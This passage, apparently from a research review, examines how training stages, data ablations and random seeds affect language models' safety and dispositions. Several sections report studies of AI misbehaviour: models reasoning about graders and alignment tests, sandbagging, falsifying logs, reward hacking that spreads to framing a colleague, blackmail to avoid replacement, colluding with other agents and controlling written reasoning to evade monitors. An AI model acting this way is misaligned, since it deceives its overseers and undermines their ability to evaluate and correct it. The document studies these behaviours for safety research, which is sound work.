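A researcher can partly separate the effect of writing out reasoning from the effect of training by changing how a model answers without changing its weights. Latif and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, which have a switch for written reasoning. Turning it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. Olmo 3 has no such switch, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gets a similar effect by starting each Think response with an empty reasoning section.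 Using this method on the safety tests would show how much of the gap between the branches comes from writing out the reasoning.

The RL-Zero models show why "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to treat as a single cause. All five start from the same base model, which has an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench. The rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% on the mix, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general tasks. Each figure comes from one training run, but a spread this wide suggests that the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

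### Does DPO make Olmo 3 less safe?

Alparslan et al. and Latif et al. both saw a bad tendency increase after DPO. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a larger increase, in compliance with harmful requests framed as role-play. Olmo 3 7B complied with these requests 39.3% of the time after SFT and 70.0% after DPO. With 50 responses per prompt at each checkpoint, the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But the prompts came from a group selected because the model seemed vulnerable to them only after DPO. The result therefore shows that DPO can greatly increase compliance, but it is weak evidence about the average harmful request.

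By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score for the 7B Think model improved from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 at the end of training. Whether safety improved or worsened therefore depends on the test. Someone worried about role-play has good reason to examine the DPO stage, but this evidence doesn't support a general claim that DPO made the model less safe.

The length of reinforcement learning also mattered for the 32B Think model. Its safety score rose from 65.3 after DPO to 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then to 83.6 after the institute continued the same run to 2,300 steps. Most of the gain came from extra passes through the same prompts. A researcher who had stopped at the original release would have concluded that reinforcement learning had little effect on safety.

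### Reasoning about graders at OpenAI

Developers of closed models can run the same design on unreleased checkpoints. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI followed its o3 model through part of the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities, before any safety training, and looked for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario. The paper calls this metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves.

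They ran the checkpoints on difficult engineering tasks and on scenarios that give a model an incentive to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log or deliberately doing badly on a test. An AI monitor read the model's written reasoning and flagged metagaming.

Metagaming increased on both groups of tests. On the tempting scenarios, the share of responses in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such scenarios. On the engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't started calling everything an alignment test.

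Two further checks make this more convincing than a plain before-and-after comparison:

- In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. More reasoning overall therefore can't explain the increase.
- In one scenario, the model learns that a high test score will block its deployment. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased during training. When the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, there was no significant increase.

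The second check compares two versions of a prompt at the same checkpoints. It shows that training made the model more responsive to a particular incentive, which a single prompt could not have shown.

The model's actions did not follow its reasoning in any simple way. In a scenario about falsifying answers to a safety survey, metagaming increased, but the rate of misaligned actions went up and down with no clear net change. After the later training that produced the released model, the scenarios diverged:

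| Scenario | Metagaming, end of capability training | Metagaming, released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misaligned actions in the log scenario also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight there or only stopped writing about it.

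The model's vocabulary also changed. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare early in training and later often referred to outside oversight, so a keyword list written for the first checkpoint would have missed many later cases. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the checkpoints and recipe are private, but OpenAI reports that metagaming also increased during more recent training runs.

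Size and reinforcement learning can also have opposite effects. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports that models' ability to control their written reasoning rose with size in two open-weight families but fell more than tenfold during one reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3 7B. This ability could help models evade monitoring.

### Training new branches from Olmo

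Saved checkpoints show only what happened in the developer's run. To find out what would have happened under different training, a researcher has to train a new branch, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Olmo 3.

Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning then misbehaved in unrelated situations. This kind of cheating, earning the reward without doing the task, is called reward hacking. The institute's researchers tried to reproduce the result with open models, including Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B. Their coding tasks had three deliberate loopholes, one of which let the model end the program before the tests could fail.

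In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt did not mention the loopholes. Instead, the researchers trained the base models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them, then did a short round of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning. The Olmo models learned to cheat in both versions.

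The researchers then tested the models for wider misbehaviour. These are the results for the version with synthetic documents, which used two seeds per model:

| Model | Average misbehaviour across tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% |
| 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% |
| 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% |
| 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% |

The experiment's main strength is a control branch, in which the models went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The 32B models misbehaved significantly more than their control. The evidence that cheating caused the misbehaviour is weaker at 7B, even though its rate is higher, because the 7B control also misbehaved more after training. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the whole increase at 7B to cheating.

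At the 32B checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the synthetic documents had already increased misbehaviour, even though the model had not yet had any chance to cheat for reward. In Anthropic's experiment, such documents had no effect by themselves.

So cheating sometimes led to wider misbehaviour, but much less consistently than a single dramatic example would suggest. Most of the increase came from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. The timing of the tests also mattered. One 32B run learned to cheat and later stopped, so testing only its final checkpoint could have missed the problem. The researchers tested every checkpoint in one run, and in the others they chose a checkpoint just after cheating peaked.

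### Ingredients, order and repeat runs

Measuring every checkpoint perfectly still wouldn't show which ingredient of a stage caused a change. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have reduced power-seeking because it rewards narrow, checkable tasks. Among other possible explanations, they list a constraint that keeps the model close to a reference version. The recipe doesn't fully match either explanation. Ettinger and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and about a fifth of their prompts were general chat, for which another language model scored the quality of the answers. Its scoring could have discouraged scheming answers even if the mathematics and code had no effect. Testing this would require repeating the stage without the chat prompts.

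A path also follows the stages in only one order. The effect of RLVR might depend on the DPO before it, but the released checkpoints can't show whether it does, because none went straight from SFT to RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a model at 7B to see whether DPO was worth keeping. The table gives average scores on ten capability tests, and the models trained with RLVR had 1,000 steps of it.

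| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points with it, an interaction of −0.4, so the two stages contributed almost independently to average capability. They might still interact in their effect on power-seeking, and the same four models would be a good way to test this. Testing whether the order of the stages matters would require one more branch, with RLVR before DPO.

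Finally, a result from one training run may not hold for another. Kou and colleagues found that the 7B Olmo 3 model rarely used "wait" after pretraining (0.04 times per 1,000 tokens) but used it often after midtraining (4.03). In the released RL-Zero mathematics run, the rate rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own reinforcement learning recipe, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times that of the base model, compared with 1.58 times in the released run. The increase therefore came from something in the released run rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

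The confidence intervals around a path don't cover this uncertainty. They describe how much the same training run's score might change with other test items or sampled answers.

A trend is less likely to be an accident of one training run if it appears in several lineages. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much models' explanations of their answers help to predict their behaviour, and found that this rose over post-training in both the Think and Instruct branches and at both sizes. But these lineages share a developer and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seeing the same rise after repeating the training with new seeds, or in another developer's models.

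## Changing one training ingredient and testing the result at larger scale

Comparing checkpoints can show that a stage of training changed a behaviour, but each stage mixes many ingredients. An ablation tests one of them by training the model twice and changing only that ingredient. Both runs should use the same number of tokens and the same compute. Any later stages should also be identical, because a difference in SFT or preference training could hide or imitate the ingredient's effect.

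This gets harder when the ingredient is data. Suppose a researcher suspects that web pages about rogue AI make a model behave worse, and these pages make up a tenth of the training text. Something has to fill the gap they leave:

| What fills the gap | What changes besides the removal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model trains on a tenth fewer tokens |
| A second pass through some of the remaining text | The model sees some documents twice |
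| New text on other subjects from the same sources | Little, if the new text has a similar style and quality |
| The same pages with only the relevant details rewritten | Very little, though the rewriting may leave traces of its own |

Rewriting gives the cleanest comparison where it's possible. New text from the same sources is the next best choice.

Adding data causes a similar problem. A model that trains on extra documents about well-behaved AI may change because of their content, but also because of the extra training or the documents' style, which is often unusual. A placebo condition isolates the effect of the content by training another copy of the model on the same number of tokens from documents that look similar but have nothing to do with the behaviour.

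### Pythia's pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues rewrote part of Pythia's training data in an early ablation. They went back to a checkpoint near the end of training and repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7% of the run) with the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They did this at four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%) this way.

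One test, WinoBias, measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped pronoun for a person with a given occupation. This preference weakened at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. A second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias on this test also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, although these started with more bias. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

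Only the pronouns in the training text differed, so this comparison is much more informative than one between models trained on two different text collections, which would also differ in subject, quality and order. The effect is also striking because the models had already been trained once on all of this text with its original pronouns, and the learning rate had fallen to about 11% of its peak when the 7% version began.

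Replacing "he" with "she" weakens the link between certain jobs and men, but it also makes "she" more common overall. A third run could have shown which change mattered by shuffling the pronouns at random while keeping the original number of each. That would have broken the link without making "she" more common.

### How pretraining text portrays AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the method to a disposition. They asked whether a model that reads about misbehaving AI becomes more likely to misbehave itself. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. There were four main conditions:

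- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text.
- The filtered model trained on text from which a list of blocked terms had removed most discussion of AI.
- The misalignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that choose harmful actions.
- The alignment model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that consider such actions and decide against them.

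The synthetic documents added about 1% to the training text. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, and Tice and colleagues filled the gap by repeating documents that had passed the filter. The filtered model was therefore pretrained on 453.5 billion unique tokens instead of 500 billion. The repetition probably matters little, but it is a second difference between the runs.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Some scenarios were based on articles and the rest on a textbook. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents only for the scenarios based on articles.

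These are the shares of misaligned choices. The figures after post-training are for tests without a system prompt.

| Model | Articles, before post-training | Articles, after | Textbook, before | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Misalignment | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Alignment | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

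The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after post-training. On the article scenarios, the gap between the alignment model and the unfiltered one shrank from 35.5 points to 21.7. The benefit of filtering shrank proportionally more, from 13.8 points to 4.1.

The results for the misalignment documents are harder to interpret. Before post-training, they made the model slightly worse on the article scenarios and had almost no effect on the textbook ones. After post-training, the same model was safer than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A researcher who tested only the base models would have got the direction of the effect on the finished assistant wrong.

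Another model, trained on filtered text with the alignment documents added, completes a two-by-two design. Filtering alone lowered the final rate on the article scenarios from 34.9% to 30.8%. With the alignment documents added, the rate was 15.6% for the filtered model and 13.2% for the unfiltered one, so filtering no longer helped.

The alignment documents seem to have reduced capability only slightly. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, a drop too small to explain such a large change in the choices. But each condition had only one training run, so the study's error bars cover variation in how the question was worded and ordered, not variation between training runs.

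### Content or place in pretraining?

The study's title attributes the effect to pretraining. To test whether the documents would work just as well later in training, Tice and colleagues added them only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These runs started from the unfiltered model's checkpoints, so they are cleaner comparisons than the full runs, in which the order of the data also changed.

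| Documents | When the model read them | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Alignment | Extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
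| Misalignment | Extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The objection largely holds for the alignment documents. Adding half a billion tokens of them at the very end of base training worked almost as well as spreading eleven times as many throughout, so a developer could add them to an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

The effect of the misalignment documents does seem to depend on when the model is trained on them. After post-training, the models trained on them late chose misaligned actions about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model and 27% for the model trained on them throughout. But the quantity of these documents changed along with the timing, and a run with half a billion tokens of them spread throughout pretraining would show which was responsible.

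It is also unclear which part of the content matters. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 alignment documents for each article scenario, so the training text closely resembled the test. The effect carried over to the textbook scenarios, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. But those scenarios covered the same subjects in the same format as the article scenarios.

Two other sets of documents did much worse. One added kind AI companions to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other told stories about a virtuous character identified by a special token. Tice and colleagues accept that their main documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test. The results are therefore good evidence that text about a specific kind of choice affects that choice, but much weaker evidence that a favourable picture of AI improves behaviour in general.

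### OpenAI's test before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of the alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. They then applied SFT and RLVR to all three, using mathematics, code and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar capabilities.

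On the multiple-choice scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the alignment version best and the misalignment version worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook scenarios.

The results were different on the seven chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to draw out deception, and a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to avoid replacement. The alignment and misalignment versions scored about the same on five of the seven. The alignment version did better on blackmail, and the misalignment version on concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both versions did at least as well as the model that had read neither set.

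The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acts as an agent. The alignment version was the best at avoiding falsified logs and collusion with other agents, but the worst at checking long documents honestly.

Documents about bad behaviour improved the chat scores about as much as documents about good behaviour, so the cause is probably something that the two sets share. Without the misalignment condition, the better scores would have looked like proof that models imitate the good behaviour they read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning. The better final score of Tice and colleagues' full misalignment model fits this explanation.

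The two sets also share a synthetic style, and both gave the model 340 million tokens of training that the baseline didn't have. A control model trained on synthetic news stories and film plots about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have shown whether the subject matters. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without improving their behaviour in real use.

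The OpenAI experiment found smaller gaps in larger models, but it also used different pretraining, added RLVR, left out safety training and had the models reason before they answered. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gaps, so the result doesn't establish that the effect fades in larger models.

### What a placebo adds

Baines, Bostock and colleagues' *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) included a placebo control. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who minimise cost. A control group trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. The models in the main comparisons ranged from 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters. All of them then went through the same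 basic SFT, followed by fine-tuning on examples of the task.

In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Models trained on documents about the charter followed these five rules almost perfectly, but so did the control models. Without the control models, a reader might have attributed the effect of the fine-tuning to the documents.

The documents did help with the two rules that the fine-tuning left out. In the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, they raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53%. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they raised it only from 26% to 37%.

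Baines and colleagues then tested which part of the documents produced the benefit. Many documents contained worked examples of a clerk applying the rules. The researchers replaced the examples for the two missing rules with descriptions of the same rules, using the same number of tokens. The benefit shrank in both models. Because the subject and the amount of text stayed the same, the loss must come mainly from removing the examples.

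Matching the later training stages was just as important. When every fine-tuning example was consistent with both following the charter and minimising cost, the GLM model trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. After the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour lowest cost, the figure fell to 13%, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Two ablations of the same documents could easily disagree because 2% of their fine-tuning data differed, or because one measured the model's stated views and the other measured its decisions.

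The type of post-training also made a difference. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over the control when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In this part of the study, the control was trained on 50 million tokens and the charter model on 190 million, so they were no longer matched in token count. The mismatch affects both figures, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Most of the study's conditions had only one seed.

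### Varying the problems in reasoning training

The ingredients of RLVR can be tested in the same way. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, varied the subject of the training problems and measured monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can tell what influenced its answer. They slipped hints into test questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is

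monitorability = (share of influenced answers correctly flagged) × (share of other answers correctly passed)

A monitor that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer scores 0.64. One that flags everything scores zero.

The researchers trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, a mix of all four, or the mix without instruction following. In the last training order below, they trained the models for 600 steps on the mix without instruction following and then for 600 on instruction following.

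| Training problems | Highest score, Qwen3-4B | Highest score, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four subjects | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All except instruction following, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The ablation compares the second and third rows. Removing instruction following lowered the highest score by 0.091 in one model and 0.080 in the other. Extra training on the remaining subjects replaced it, so the drop could partly reflect that change.

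The last row has the best scores, but its models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. The extra steps also gave them more chances to reach a high score, since Xiong and colleagues report the best point of each run. A fair test of the training order would use 800 steps in total and compare the final checkpoints.

The improvement was not simply a by-product of capability. Better task scores went with higher monitorability in some subjects and lower monitorability in others. Training on instruction following alone made the smaller model considerably worse at the tasks.

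Xiong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the smaller model's mathematics problems. Average monitorability was 0.39 with easy problems and 0.21 with hard ones. But the model seldom solved the hard problems, so it received few rewards to learn from over the same number of steps. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the amount of useful feedback.

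Some results differed between the two models. Training on instruction following alone beat training on the mix without it in the 4-billion-parameter model, but did worse in the smaller one. The two models are also not very different from each other, because DeepSeek built the smaller one on a Qwen model.

### Why one base model is not enough

Experiments with random rewards show that relying on one base model can be misleading. A random reward works as a placebo for reinforcement learning, since the model goes through the same training but the reward carries no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

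Training with correct rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 29.1 points. Training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. On this model and test, correct rewards therefore added only about 8 points more than random rewards did.

Llama and OLMo 2 models hardly improved with random rewards, and some got worse. A researcher who tried a new reward only on Qwen could have concluded that it taught the model mathematics, when almost any reward would have had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues repeated two published training methods and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

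Researchers still disagree about the cause. They have proposed three main explanations:

- *A bias in the algorithm.* GRPO, the training algorithm used here, limits how far one update can push a token's probability, commonly to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can hit the lower limit at 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach. If random rewards push up and down equally often, likely tokens therefore gain overall. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this strengthens habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a useful one, which is to reason in the form of computer code. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it did so and 28.0% when it didn't.
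- *Memorised test questions.* *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar split with incorrect rewards, which helped Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo 2.
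- *A stronger starting model.* *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias in the algorithm is too small to matter and that its own training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's. In its account, a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that a random reward could strengthen by accident.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, complicated all three by testing many checkpoints of the same models. They applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning to OLMo 2 7B at different points in its pretraining and midtraining. The problems were newly generated school-level arithmetic, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

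| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens of pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | Not given here | 26.8 points |

The architecture, number of parameters and reinforcement learning recipe stayed the same. Between the last two rows, the model had only about 0.1% more training, though on a different kind of data. The effect of a reward can therefore depend heavily on where a base model is in its training, so it is too simple to say that OLMo doesn't respond to random rewards.

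The eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain varied widely. Four reached accuracies between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across all 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether better answers explain the difference. They trained the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from early midtraining on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The later checkpoint gained more in both cases, so the gain depends on the model itself as well as on the quality of the answers.

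The pattern in Olmo 3 7B was similar, but large gains from random rewards appeared later in midtraining. In SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, correct rewards worked well and random rewards remained weak at every checkpoint tested. SmolLM2 differs from the OLMo models in size, data and training, so any of these may explain the result.

All these results concern accuracy, but the same precautions make sense for studying dispositions. A researcher who suspects that a certain reward makes models flatter their users should also train with random rewards, and test both rewards on base models from at least two developers.

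### Do small ablations predict larger models?

Most ablations use small models because training large ones takes so much compute. The results may not carry over to larger models if the changed ingredient interacts with scale, meaning that its effect depends on model size. Repeating the ablation at every size would test for this directly, but developers usually want to know before training the large models.

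DataDecide, with its 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, offers the best public test. Magnusson and colleagues took every possible pair of datasets and asked whether small models picked the same winner as the models with 1 billion parameters. They call the result decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Ranking the datasets by the average benchmark score of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset for the large models in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Small and large models were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, so each small model took roughly 2% of a large one's compute.

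The researchers also tried eight methods that fit scaling laws to several small sizes. The basic version works in two steps. It predicts the loss from compute C, then predicts accuracy from the loss L:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Everything except C and L is a constant fitted separately for each dataset. The datasets are then ranked by their predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters. None of the eight methods led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. Fitting requires models of at least three sizes, which spreads the compute over more runs, and each fitted curve adds its own error.

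The reliability of these predictions varied widely by benchmark. Small models predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used at full size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the models reached full size.

The choice of metric also mattered. Training on better data may raise the probability a small model assigns to the right answer, even if the model never chooses that answer. When Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities to compare small models, they could predict which data would do better at larger scale more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, with 0.01% of the compute.

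Decision accuracy gives a wrong choice between two nearly equal datasets the same weight as a serious mistake. It also doesn't measure how much better one dataset is than the other, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a model is safe enough.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for dispositions such as flattery or deception, and there are reasons to expect a lower figure. In Baines and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model showed no change in behaviour at any amount of midtraining tested, while the larger models changed a great deal. Someone who ran the ablation only at 4 billion parameters would have dismissed an ingredient that works at 12 billion. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with answer formats, reinforcement learning had opposite effects at 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia's pronoun experiment is more encouraging because the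 effect had the same direction at all four sizes, but someone who tested only a small model would still have underestimated it.

Post-training adds another source of error, even when model size stays the same. Before post-training, the four main models of Tice and colleagues ranked from safest to least safe as alignment, filtered, unfiltered and misalignment. Afterwards, the order was alignment, misalignment, filtered and unfiltered. The two rankings agreed on which model was safer in four of the six pairs, so the base models' ranking had a decision accuracy of 67%.

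Measuring decision accuracy for a disposition would require a version of DataDecide with post-training. Training five recipes at two sizes would take ten models and give ten pairs of recipes to compare, with the same SFT and preference training for every model. Small models may rarely produce the flattering answer, so they could be scored on the probability they assign to it. Until someone does this, a small ablation is a reasonable way to choose which ingredients to test at a larger size, but finding no effect in a small ablation is only weak evidence that an ingredient is harmless.

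## Repeating training runs to measure chance variation

Most of the experiments described so far trained one model for each combination of size and recipe. Suppose small-A gives in to a user's wrong opinion on 20% of questions and large-A on 24%. The difference may come from size or from chance, since a second small-A trained with another random seed might have scored 23%. With only one run per combination, the researcher can't tell whether 4 points is more than the usual difference between two runs of the same recipe at the same size.

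*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated runs as the control condition of a training experiment, because they show what happens when only the seed changes. In that project, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argue that testing one checkpoint supports claims about that set of weights, but claims about the training procedure need several runs. Questions about scale and recipe concern the procedure, so they also need several runs.

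### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What varies | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Starting weights and data order | More pretraining runs |
| Post-training seed | Order of examples; in reinforcement learning, also the model's attempts | More post-training runs |
| Hardware and software | Tiny rounding differences that can grow during training | More runs, even with the same seed |
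| Sampled responses | The random choice of each token in an answer | More responses per prompt |
| Test items | Which questions the test happens to contain | More questions |
| Judge | Mistakes in labelling the answers | Human labels, or a second judge |

Chance variation can be large. On small mathematics tests, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the seed used to sample answers changed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe.

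Results also vary with the random seed used in post-training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same data. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured agreement with Democratic positions over three seeds. The typical standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training path, and DPO generally reduced it. An estimate of chance variation from one set-up therefore does not reliably apply to another.

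### What a bootstrap over test items leaves out

Many papers give a confidence interval from a bootstrap over test questions. The researcher draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculates the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions. If each question has one sampled answer, the interval also includes the random variation from sampling those answers.

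But every draw scores the same trained model, so the interval doesn't include variation from the pretraining seed, the post-training seed or the hardware. It also doesn't account for any mistake that the judge makes consistently.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two kinds of error. If each run has its own random set of test items, the variance of a run's score is

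Var(score) = σ² + v

where σ² is the variance between training runs and v is the variance from the test items. A larger test shrinks only v. Take a model that flatters users on 30% of 1,000 questions. The error from the questions is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. If runs differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total error is about 2.5 points. A test with a hundred times as many questions would only reduce it to 2.0.

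Researchers usually test all runs on the same questions, so much of the chance variation from the choice of questions cancels when they compare two recipes. This makes the variation between runs even more important.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method draws both runs and questions at random, with replacement. They demonstrate it on 25 pretraining runs of BERT, an older language model. The method works less well with very few runs, since drawing three times from three runs can produce only ten different sets.

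Variation between training runs can be modest on capability tests. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. They report that the standard deviation between runs was generally well below the 95% interval from test items. This compares one standard deviation with an interval that spans about two standard errors in each direction. When the standard deviation is also multiplied by 1.96, it exceeds the item interval on five of the 14 benchmarks listed. The scaled figure is less than half the item interval on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 questions (0.4 points against 0.9), but larger than the interval on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which these models scored near chance (1.1 against 0.7).

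All ten models also saw the data in the same order, so the study measured only part of the variation. But keeping the order constant may not remove much of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds, changing only the starting weights, and still found substantial differences in benchmark scores.

### Ten runs at each of five sizes

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation at five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They added nine pretraining runs to the existing one at each size. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches.

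Accuracy was mostly stable from run to run, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had loss spikes during training and ended with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A researcher who had picked one of these ten runs at random would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier, and might then have concluded that the extra size brought little benefit. Three runs picked at random from the ten would include at least one outlier 53% of the time, but their scores would then differ visibly.

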